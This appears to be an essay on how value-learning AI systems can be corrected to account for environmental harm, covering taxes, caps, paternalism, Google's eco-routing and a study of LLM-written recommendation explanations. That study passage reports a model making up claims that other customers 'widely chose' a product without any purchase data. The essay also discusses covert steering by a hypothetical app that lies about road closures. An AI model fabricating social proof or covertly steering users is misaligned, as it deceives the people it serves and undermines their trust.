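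Limits are hardest to apply when they conflict. Suppose an AI system runs a town's electricity supply, which comes from a gas plant and a hydroelectric plant that diverts water from a stretch of river. The town needs 40 megawatt-hours (MWh) this evening. One limit requires the system to leave at least 20 cubic metres of water a second in the river for the fish. In a drought the river carries only 30, so the system can divert 10, enough for 10 MWh. Another limit allows it to emit 10 tonnes of carbon dioxide, enough for 20 MWh from gas at half a tonne each. That leaves the system 10 MWh short. It can exceed the carbon limit by 5 tonnes, leave the fish half the water they need, or cut the town's supply by a quarter.

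Kazeev and Phan argue that, in general, a system should refuse when no action satisfies every constraint. That works for a chatbot, but a power system that refuses to act causes a blackout. They do resolve some conflicts within their floor. For instance, if a law requires a system to omit something, the system should comply as narrowly as possible and disclose the omission where it legally can. But this doesn't help a system choose between two environmental limits.

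Pérez-Ortiz would show people the trade-off and let them deliberate. In this case, each cubic metre a second left in the river adds half a tonne of carbon dioxide to emissions. Knowing this helps a planner who has several months to decide, but at six in the evening the system needs a decision that somebody has already made. Under Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' approach, the fishing club, the utility and the townspeople could agree beforehand to give the fish priority during the spawning season, provided they foresaw the drought.

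Such a priority rule still implies a valuation. If the system burns the extra gas to protect the fish for one evening, it causes about $950 of climate damage, at $190 a tonne. With fixed limits, a system doesn't have to weigh harms against each other on an ordinary evening, but it still has to in a drought.

### Taxing or capping the harm

A government can change the market choices themselves by charging people for environmental harm or restricting it. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue that people have to align the economy with human wellbeing and the environment before they can expect the same of AI. They belong to the post-growth school, which holds that rich countries should stop pursuing growth in national output. Its scholars give three main reasons: output is closely tied to the use of energy and materials, extra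 income adds little to wellbeing once people have met their needs, and growth in rich countries has been slowing anyway.

O'Neill and colleagues fear that developing very capable AI in a growth-driven economy would amount to training it to pursue growth at humanity's expense. They don't give enough support for this claim. The systems that learned from routes, recipe ratings and sales pitches did not have the goal of raising national output. A weaker claim is easier to defend: systems that learn from markets where prices leave out harm learn to neglect that harm. This still gives governments a reason to correct the prices.

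O'Neill and colleagues want AI to help with satisficing rather than optimising, which means meeting several thresholds at once without pushing any one goal to the extreme. They take the thresholds from the economist Kate Raworth's "Doughnut", whose inner edge marks what people need and outer edge marks what the planet can bear. Among other policies, they propose caps on energy and material use, including by data centres, as well as Pigouvian taxes and more public deliberation.

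Satisficing would remove the incentive to gain a little more output regardless of the environmental harm. But it settles what to do only if some available action meets every threshold, and the world is far from meeting them all. O'Neill and colleagues report that humanity has crossed seven of nine planetary boundaries while billions of people cannot meet their essential needs. In their illustrative scenario, AI improves health and education but worsens climate change and water use. A satisficing system would have to choose which shortfall to reduce first, much like the system that was 10 MWh short.

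Many economists support pricing environmental harm without accepting the case against growth. In 2019, more than 3,500 American economists signed a statement calling for a steadily rising carbon tax, with the revenue returned to citizens in equal payments. They argued that using a price instead of less efficient regulations would promote growth. On this view, a tax shrinks the polluting part of the economy while the rest expands. Britain's domestic emissions, for example, roughly halved between 1990 and 2022 while its economy grew by almost 80%, though the fall is smaller counting emissions from making its imports. O'Neill and colleagues doubt that growth can be separated from pollution far enough. They expect that if AI makes production more efficient, people will produce and consume much more.

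The example of the 1,000 buyers illustrates this disagreement. With a tax of 3 for each unit's harm, they buy 5 units each. If an AI system finds a process that saves 1 per unit without increasing the harm per unit, they buy 6 units each. The harm each suffers then rises from 15 to 18, which is the rebound that worries O'Neill and colleagues. Welfare still rises from 12.5 to 18 if the government returns the tax revenue, because the buyers value the extra unit at more than its full cost. A cap of 5 units would prevent the rebound and give a welfare of 17.5. The tax is therefore slightly better if every unit of harm is equally bad, but the cap is much better if an ecosystem collapses once the harm passes 16.

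Either instrument has to apply to the harm, not the product. In the earlier example, the new process saves 1 per unit but adds 4 of harm. If the government taxes the harm, the old process costs the buyer 5 per unit and the new one 8, so a system that maximises the learned reward rejects the new process even if it has no concern for third parties. If the government instead charges a flat 3 on each unit of the product, the new process costs the buyer 4, so the system adopts it. Buyers then take 6 units each, and welfare falls to −6.

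Even a well-designed tax does not reveal how much people care about preventing the harm it reduces. The table shows what a learner would infer from buyers' choices under the old process if it also observed the harm but had no record of the tax.

| Tax per unit | Units bought | Harm weight inferred |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 1 | 7 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 |

The inferred weight is essentially the tax divided by the harm, though the figures are rounded. It therefore depends on the tax the legislature chose and is correct only if the legislature set that tax correctly. A learner that does record the tax attributes the purchases to price alone and again infers a weight of 0.001. Caps have the same effect. If the government limits purchases and lets people trade permits, a permit costs 3 when the limit is 5 units each and 1 when it is 7. The permit price measures what buyers would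 pay to pollute more, not the harm the pollution causes.

A tax on environmental harm can protect people from a system that has to pay it, even though the system has learned nothing about why the harm matters. The protection ends when the government repeals the tax or the system moves to a country without one.

O'Neill and colleagues suggest that advanced AI might eventually let societies allocate goods by need instead of price, with citizens choosing among the plans it proposes. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues are sceptical of central planning because a planner would have to infer everyone's preferences and coordinate production across the world. An AI planner would also have to know what people need, including what they should be protected from, so it could not replace prices until someone had worked out how to learn values from incomplete evidence.

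### What each correction depends on

| Correction | What someone has to know | Whose judgement it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' judgements | What people think should happen once they understand the harm, and whether they would accept the cost | Voters or assembly members, and whoever words the question |
| Welfare of those affected | Who they are, how badly the harm affects each of them, and how to compare them | The affected people where they can speak for themselves, and guardians or designers where they cannot |
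| Norms and limits | How much harm is tolerable in total, and which limit gives way in a conflict | The negotiators, or whoever fixes the floor |
| Tax or cap | The damage per unit for a tax, or the safe quantity for a cap | Legislators and the experts who advise them |

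## Whether the correction is paternalism

Each of these corrections can make a system choose something its user would not have chosen. A shopping assistant that counts $190 of damage for every tonne of carbon dioxide will buy the $22 product for a shopper whose past purchases suggest she would have taken the $20 one. She could reasonably ask who gave it permission to spend an extra $2 of her money, and she might call it paternalism. Whether a correction is paternalistic depends on whom the designer is trying to protect.

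### Whom the correction protects

According to Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2002), one person acts paternalistically towards another if she interferes with his liberty or autonomy without his consent, and does so only because she believes it will improve his welfare or promote his "interests, values, or good".

The assistant arguably interferes with the shopper's choice, and it didn't ask her. But it buys the cleaner product to protect the people whom the emissions would harm, and her own share of that harm is negligible. It isn't acting for her good, so this isn't paternalism. *Paternalism* (Suber, 1999) defines the term more briefly, as acting for another person's good without that person's consent, and this definition leads to the same result.

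The correction can avoid paternalism and still be unjustified. Someone who steals $2 from a shopper to give to a clean-air charity isn't being paternalistic, but the theft still wrongs the shopper.

John Stuart Mill's harm principle, from *On Liberty* (1859), allows society to use power over an adult against his will only to prevent harm to other people. His own good is not a sufficient reason. Mill added that harm to others does not always justify interfering. For example, a candidate who gets a job harms the other applicants, but nobody should stop her. So a designer who has shown that a purchase harms other people must still show that preventing the harm is worth what it costs the buyer. The shopper's extra $2 passes this test if damage is valued at $190 a tonne, because it prevents $5.70 of damage, but it fails at $51 a tonne.

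Dworkin considers a ban on making cigarettes paternalistic because it protects smokers, who know the risk and accept it. He calls this paternalism "impure" because the ban also restricts people other than those it protects. He does not consider it paternalistic to stop a factory from polluting the air, because the people who breathe the air never agreed to the harm. By the same reasoning, a shop's recommender is paternalistic if it hides a paint because the fumes harm whoever uses it, but not if it hides the paint because the factory that makes it poisons a river.

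The 1,000 buyers are a harder case. They all buy the polluting product and all suffer from it, so a limit of 5 units each protects exactly the people it restricts, which is how Dworkin describes "pure" paternalism. But nearly all the harm a buyer suffers comes from the other 999, and the limit protects her from them. Mill discussed a similar case in his *Principles of Political Economy*, in which factory workers would all be better off with a nine-hour day, but each would gain by working ten hours while the others stopped at nine. He argued that a law limiting the hours would give effect to the workers' judgement of their own interests rather than overrule it.

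A buyer who votes for the limit has not agreed to be the only one who keeps to it. If an assistant noticed her vote and held only her to 5 units, she would lose 4.5, and the harm she suffers would fall by less than 0.01. Other people would be spared about 9 of harm, which may be a good reason to do it, but the assistant could not honestly tell her that this was what she voted for.

### What the user "really" wants

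Telling a shopper that she is an environmentalist at heart, and that the assistant is only buying what she really wants, is more paternalistic than overruling her for the sake of strangers, because Dworkin's definition of paternalism covers promoting a person's values as well as her welfare. A designer may be tempted to tell her this because it sounds more respectful.

Dworkin distinguishes weak paternalism, which corrects the means people choose to reach their own ends, from strong paternalism, which corrects the ends. A designer might defend the correction as weak paternalism, on the grounds that the shopper wants a stable climate and buying the dirtier product is a poor way to get one. But buying the cleaner product is nearly useless to her for that purpose too, since 30 kg of carbon dioxide makes no difference she could ever notice. Spending the extra $2 makes much more sense as a way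 to help other people.

Sometimes the shopper wants the greener product, and the system has evidence of it. If she searches for recycled paper, showing her recycled paper is ordinary good service. Nguyen and colleagues' agents, which check a shopping session for signs of interest in green products, could do this when the signs are clear. A guess based on what similar shoppers bought is much weaker, because those purchases are mostly evidence about other people.

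### Savings that buyers overlook

Corrections can also become paternalistic when they count benefits to the user herself. Someone who buys a car without thinking about fuel costs creates an internality, because she will pay for the fuel later. Allcott and Sunstein (2015), in *Regulating Internalities*, describe such a buyer with a simple model. She buys a product if

v − b > p

where v is what the product is really worth to her, b is the part of that value she overlooks, and p is the price. Now let e be the harm to other people that the purchase prevents. A designer who adds e to the learned reward is protecting others. A designer who adds b is protecting the buyer from her own mistake, and without her consent this is paternalism.

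Suppose an efficient car costs $1,000 more than a less efficient one and saves $1,200 of petrol over its life, in today's money. The buyer counts only 76% of future fuel costs, so she values the saving at $912 and chooses the less efficient car. The $288 she ignores is b. At $3 a gallon, the efficient car saves 400 gallons, which would emit about 3.6 tonnes of carbon dioxide. At $190 a tonne, e is about $675, leaving aside fuel taxes and other pollution. Adding e to the buyer's own $912 gives nearly $1,600, which exceeds the extra $1,000, so the efficient car is justified whether or not the buyer made a mistake.

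The answer would be the same at any carbon price above about $25 a tonne. But at the $7 used by the first Trump administration, e is only $25, and the case for the efficient car depends on the claim that the buyer has misjudged her own interests.

US fuel economy standards raised this problem on a much larger scale. Gayer and Viscusi (2013) argue in *Overriding consumer preferences with energy regulations* that the agencies that set them assumed, without evidence, that consumers are irrational. According to a working paper with the same title (Gayer and Viscusi, 2012), the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimated that its proposed standards for cars and light trucks would cost $177 billion and bring $521 billion in benefits. But 85% of the benefits were savings to buyers, mainly on fuel, and only 9% came from lower carbon dioxide emissions. Without the buyers' savings, the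 benefits came to $81 billion, less than half the cost.

Gayer and Viscusi think that buyers usually have good reasons for passing up a more efficient car. It may have less legroom or slower acceleration, and the agencies' analyses left out such features. Buyers also differ in how much they drive. Regulators make mistakes too. A government audit found that the Energy Star programme had certified bogus products. If buyers lack information, Gayer and Viscusi would give it to them before considering a mandate.

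Their defence of consumers covers only choices that affect the consumers themselves. They accept that even rational buyers ignore the harm their purchases do to others, and they treat air pollution as a classic reason for government to intervene. Someone can therefore accept their whole argument about legroom and still support a correction for exhaust.

Allcott and Sunstein are more willing to let governments correct internalities, but only when people choose differently in different settings and there is a principled reason to trust the choices made in one setting more. They would rely on choices that are well informed, consider all the relevant features, are made actively rather than by default, and reflect long-run plans rather than impulse. If someone has gathered the facts, thought about them and still disagrees with the regulator, the regulator has no reason under their approach to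 overrule her.

They also correct a common inference from figures like NHTSA's. Fuel savings would make up most of the gross benefits of any fuel economy rule, even if buyers made no mistakes, because a gallon of petrol costs the driver much more than the harm that agencies attribute to it. The real puzzle is that the savings exceed the extra cost of the cars. In a 2012 NHTSA analysis, Allcott and Sunstein report a net private benefit of $475 billion, against $61 billion from reduced externalities. (Total benefits of $629 billion minus costs of $153 billion leave only $476 billion, so the $475 billion probably includes the externalities. The private part would then be about $415 billion, which is still most of it.)

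The evidence suggests that buyers aren't making mistakes large enough to leave that much money unclaimed. If buyers take fuel costs fully into account, a rise in petrol prices should raise the value of a used Prius relative to a used Hummer by a calculable amount. Allcott and Sunstein cite three studies, one of which found that buyers took 76% of future fuel costs into account, while the other two found figures closer to 100%. They conclude that the average bias is "at most moderate", even though 40% of Americans said they had not thought about fuel costs at all when they last bought a car.

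The two pairs of authors disagree more about whether regulation should correct people's mistakes than about cars, despite what their titles suggest. In an exchange with Allcott and Sunstein, summarised in the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Point/Counterpoint* (2015), Brian Mannix and Susan Dudley go further and warn against letting regulators control consumers "for their own good".

With a higher carbon price, the standards might be justified without counting buyers' savings. The climate benefit alone would have covered NHTSA's $177 billion cost if the agency had used a carbon price about 3.8 times as high. The EPA's estimate of $190 a ton is 3.7 times the working group's later figure of $51, and in 2011 the agencies were using less than $51. Whether such a rule is paternalistic can therefore depend on the price of carbon, although Gayer and Viscusi would reply that the true cost was also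 higher, because buyers lose other features they value.

Designers can't always set the two corrections independently. Allcott, Mullainathan and Taubinsky (2014), in *Energy Policy with Externalities and Internalities*, find that people who undervalue energy costs also respond less to an energy tax. The best policy then tends to combine a tax set below the value of the damage with a larger subsidy for efficient products. A designer can still record how much of a correction is for the buyer and how much is for everyone else, so that a user who rejects paternalism can ask to have the first part removed.

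### Removing bad preferences and adding missing people

Another approach is to clean up the preferences before a system acts on them. The political theorist Robert Goodin called this "laundering preferences" in a 1986 essay. He thought public debate does some of this, because people drop demands they would be ashamed to defend in front of others. The economist John Harsanyi had earlier argued that a utilitarian should leave out antisocial preferences, such as those based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He reasoned that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards people, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige anybody to help him hurt another.

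Laundering would help with a driver who modifies his truck to blow black smoke at cyclists. A learner that observed him might infer a negative harm weight, as if harm to others were a benefit, and Harsanyi's rule would raise it to zero. But the ordinary van driver has no wish to hurt anyone's lungs. His purchases imply a weight near zero to begin with, so laundering leaves them as they were. The people who breathe his exhaust are still missing from the data, and a filter can't add them. (A filter that removed every preference about other people would make matters worse, because it would also delete whatever concern for them the learner had managed to detect.)

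A designer can count the people harmed by changing the learned reward so that the model describes buyers as giving full weight to harm, or by leaving the learned reward alone and adding a separate price or limit. Either method could initially lead to the same decisions, but it is more candid to add a separate price or limit, because this doesn't misstate how much weight buyers gave to the harm.

In the example of the 1,000 buyers, a model with the learned weight of 0.001 correctly predicts that each will buy 8 units. If the designer changes the weight to 1 and still calls the result "what buyers want", that claim is false. The model now predicts 5 units each, and a factory that relied on it would make 3,000 units too few. With a separate term, the model can predict that people will buy 8 units and still rate 5 as better once everybody's harm counts. Buyers can then dispute the 5 without having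 to prove what they want.

Keeping the term separate also makes it easier to maintain. New sales data would push an altered weight back towards 0.001, but would not affect a price outside the learned reward. If the government introduces a tax on the harm, the designer can see how much to subtract. But an operator can also easily remove a separate term, and may do so when the term reduces sales. The re-ranking score with λ also keeps relevance and footprint separate, though users can't easily tell what price it implies.

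### Consumer sovereignty

Gayer and Viscusi's argument rests on consumer sovereignty, the principle that consumers are the best judges of what to buy for themselves. In 1998, the philosopher Bryan Norton, the ecologist Robert Costanza and the economist Richard Bishop attacked this principle in the journal *Ecological Economics*. They argued that preferences, which economists usually take as given, change over the decades that matter for the environment. A policy that serves today's tastes perfectly may therefore be unsustainable. They wanted societies to discuss openly and democratically which preferences to encourage.

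The economist Robert Sugden defends choice without assuming that people's preferences are stable or even consistent. In a 2004 article and in *The Community of Advantage* (2018), he argues that people have an interest in being able to get whatever they turn out to want and are willing to pay for. He also criticises behavioural economists who treat an ordinary person as a rational agent whose true preferences are hidden beneath psychological error. If there is no such inner agent, there are no true preferences of hers to discover, which threatens both Allcott and Sunstein's search for the choices that reflect true preferences and a designer's claim to know what a shopper really wants.

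Norton and his co-authors are right that preferences change, and that advertising changes them every day without democratic discussion. Their proposal is riskier when a single AI system talks to millions of people, because whoever runs the system could change what people want and then cite their new preferences as approval. Sugden gives a good reason to resist that.

His argument doesn't extend to the driver's indifference to exhaust, though. Opportunities to trade are valuable because both sides can refuse, and the neighbours couldn't refuse the exhaust. Norton and his co-authors hoped people would adopt new tastes, but a correction for harm doesn't require that. Drivers can go on liking diesel vans while a routing system takes into account the people the vans affect.

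### Covert steering and authority

Suppose a navigation app tells a driver that the road past a school is closed when it is open. He takes another road, and the children breathe cleaner air. The lie is for the children's benefit, so it isn't paternalism, but the driver is still its victim. Dworkin points out that Kantian views forbid lying even to stop people from harming others.

An assistant can steer a shopper covertly without saying anything false. It could leave the $20 product out of its results, and the shopper would never know there was anything to object to. Dworkin describes manipulation as interfering with how a person decides rather than with the choices open to her, and he counts deception and playing on emotions as examples. People dispute whether nudges also count. A nudge changes how options appear without removing any, for example by putting healthy food at eye level. Dworkin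 reports that defenders of nudging reject methods that are not transparent and would stop working if anyone advocated them publicly. Designers can apply the same test by asking whether the correction would still work if the system explained it.

Openness doesn't answer the objection that the designer had no right to set the weight. Mill's principle concerns when society may interfere, not when a software company may. A company that picks a carbon price for a billion users is settling a dispute that American elections have repeatedly reopened. The people who suffer the damage didn't choose the company, and many of its users have no practical alternative.

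A company can't avoid the problem by doing nothing, because the system then acts on the weight it learned from market choices. But the company can limit how much it decides alone, either by adopting a published estimate and naming the source or by letting users adjust the figure. Letting users adjust it gives them more control but protects third parties less, since a user who doesn't care about the harm can set it to zero.

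### Assistants, shops and agencies

A personal assistant works for its user, so it owes her loyalty, as a solicitor owes a client. A solicitor may neither bribe a judge for a client nor secretly give the client's money to a good cause. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' standards for assistants combine respect for the user's autonomy with limits on harm to others. For lawful, everyday pollution, the assistant should probably tell the shopper that the $22 product does about $5.70 less damage and ask once whether it may pay extra in such cases. If she agrees, paying extra would not be paternalistic. If most people refuse, the harm continues, and the better remedy is a tax that applies to everyone.

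A shop has more freedom, because customers know that it chooses what to stock and promote. Some product has to come first in the list, and putting the cleanest first restricts the customer no more than putting the most profitable first. The shop must still be truthful about its products, and it should disclose that footprint affects the order. Its freedom is harder to defend if it controls most of a market, because its ranking then works much like a regulation that nobody voted for.

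If the law gives them the task, public agencies have the strongest claim to set a weight for everybody, and they can compel people who disagree. In return, they should publish the weight, give reasons for it and answer objections in court. They also have the weakest excuse for covert steering, because voters can't hold an agency to account for something they don't know it is doing.

### Google's fuel-efficient routes

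Google Maps already applies an environmental correction to everyday choices. Google announced in 2021 that Maps would default to the route with the lowest carbon footprint when it took about as long as the fastest one. Google now describes this as a setting called "Prefer fuel-efficient routes". When it is on, Maps factors in fuel use as well as traffic, road conditions and the simplicity of the route. It recommends the most efficient route if the arrival time is roughly the same. If the delay is too long or the saving too small, it shows how the routes compare and lets the driver choose.

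A driver can switch the feature off by tapping the profile picture, then Settings, then Navigation, and finding the setting under "Route options". Maps then recommends the fastest route but still marks the most efficient alternative with a green leaf. Oddly, the instructions leave out whether the setting is on by default, even though many people never change a default.

Google keeps the fuel estimate separate from what the IRL system learned, so it needn't pretend that drivers' past trips revealed a wish to save carbon. Drivers can also see the other route and take it, so it is hard to call this design a serious interference with anyone's liberty.

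Google is less candid about whom the feature serves. Google's *Making AI helpful for everyone, including the planet* promotes it with the question "Looking for a route that saves time and money?" But by the company's own account, the feature changes the recommendation only when the efficient route is not the fastest, so any change it makes lengthens the trip. The picture beside the question shows a 14-minute route marked with a leaf and a 12-minute alternative.

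Google estimates that the feature helped cut emissions by over 3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2025, about what 700,000 petrol cars emit in a year. To get this figure, Google subtracts the fuel used on the efficient routes drivers chose from the fuel it predicts they would have used on the fastest routes. Nobody has independently verified the estimate, and it may be too high because some drivers would have picked the efficient route anyway.

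*New Maps updates to help you get around Europe more sustainably*, by Maguire, estimates that the feature saved 2.7 million tonnes of emissions in 2024 and was used for 500 million trips a month. If that number of trips held all year, the average saving was about 0.45 kg a trip, equivalent to burning a little under a fifth of a litre less petrol. That fuel would be worth up to 20 cents to the driver at $1 a litre, and the climate damage avoided would be worth about 9 cents at $190 a tonne. As with the fuel economy standards, most of the measured benefit goes to the person choosing.

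For a driver who values her time at $15 an hour, a one-minute delay costs 25 cents. The average trip would leave her slightly worse off, but the climate benefit would more than make up for it. A two-minute delay would cost 50 cents, which is more than the fuel savings and the climate benefit combined. The delay Google accepts therefore determines how heavily the correction weighs the climate against the driver's time, yet Google describes it only as a "small increase in driving time". Google could answer much of the objection about authority by publishing the number of minutes and letting drivers change it.

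The total effect also depends on how many people use the feature, because drivers who change routes change the traffic for everyone else. Shi, Xu and colleagues (2026) warn in *The Evolution of Eco-routing under Population Growth* that individual savings cannot simply be added up. In their model of six American cities, routing that counts carbon as well as time lowers total emissions. But when they weigh the emissions saved against the travel time added, this routing is already inefficient in some cities and becomes so in others as the population grows. They also cite earlier work in which wider use raised emissions in some cities.

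Shi and colleagues find that drivers on these routes increasingly choose shorter roads, and some of those roads become bottlenecks. A shorter road may run past a school. Google's correction counts fuel and carbon dioxide, so it could send traffic there and record an environmental gain.

### Explanations written to nudge shoppers

A language model can steer people by changing only the reasons it gives for its recommendations. Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026), in *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, tested this with 529 people recruited online. About half chose an instant coffee and the rest chose a hotel in Vienna. Each person stated and ranked their preferences, and a recommender then showed them four options that matched their most important preferences equally well. Two of the four had an environmental credential, which was recyclable or similar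 packaging for coffee and an official certificate for hotels.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a two-sentence explanation for each option. One group read only how the options matched their preferences. The other three groups also saw a green badge on the two greener options, with an explanation that either named the credential plainly, stressed the good it does, or claimed that other customers had chosen the product because of it. The table shows how often people picked one of the two greener options. The odds ratios are adjusted for factors such as age and environmental values.

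| Explanation of the greener options | Chose a greener option | Odds compared with no mention |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of the environment | 51% | 1 |
| Credential named plainly | 54% | 1.08 |
| Benefits stressed | 69% | 2.39 |
| Other customers' choices cited | 67% | 1.89 |

The results were similar for coffee and hotels. People found the choice easier when the explanation stressed benefits or cited other customers, and they were about equally satisfied in all four groups. Halimeh and colleagues conclude that plain disclosure doesn't change choices. But with about 130 people in each group, they could have missed a modest effect. Within their margin of error, plain disclosure could have raised the share to around 65%.

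The choices were hypothetical, and the researchers removed prices, ratings and real brand names so they would not affect the result. Nobody had to give anything up for the greener option. The experiment therefore shows that wording can tip a close decision, but it does not show whether wording would persuade people to pay more.

Halimeh and colleagues argue that the explanations preserve autonomy because all four options stay available. They also warn that the same methods could covertly steer people towards ends that don't serve them, and they call for systems to disclose that they are meant to persuade. They cite research finding that nudges often keep working after disclosure, but they did not test this. They didn't mention sustainability to participants before the choice, which is sensible in an experiment but would be harder to defend in a shop.

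The explanations about other customers have a worse problem. The researchers prompted the model to describe what similar customers "actually did", but gave it only the shopper's preferences and the product's attributes, with no purchase data. The model still wrote that customers had "widely chosen" a coffee for its recyclable packaging. The researchers found that 99.2% of the environmental claims matched the product's credential, but they did not check the claims about customers. These explanations would clearly fail the publicity test, since few people would be swayed if they were told the model had made up the other customers. A shop could fix this by using real sales figures, if they supported the claim.

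Stressing the benefits is easier to defend, because a shopper may not have thought about what recyclable packaging is for. But one explanation linked a hotel's certificate to "helping preserve the planet for generations to come", a large claim for a weekend stay in Vienna. Allcott and Sunstein note that an intervention meant to supply information may also subtly persuade. The choices alone don't show how much of the rise from 54% to 69% came from information and how much from persuasion.

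These explanations also sound like advice from a personal assistant. They tell a shopper that a hotel is "ideally suited for you", when they could equally come from a seller who wants to sell the room. A shopper who mistakes the seller for an assistant will trust the advice more than she should.

A value learner would also draw the wrong conclusion from these results. Under the logit rule, a 54% share implies that people value the green credential at 0.16 units of reward, and a 69% share implies 0.80, five times as much. The groups differed only in what they had read. A system trained on sales from a shop that used these explanations would treat the higher figure as the shoppers' own valuation, though most of it came from the shop's wording.
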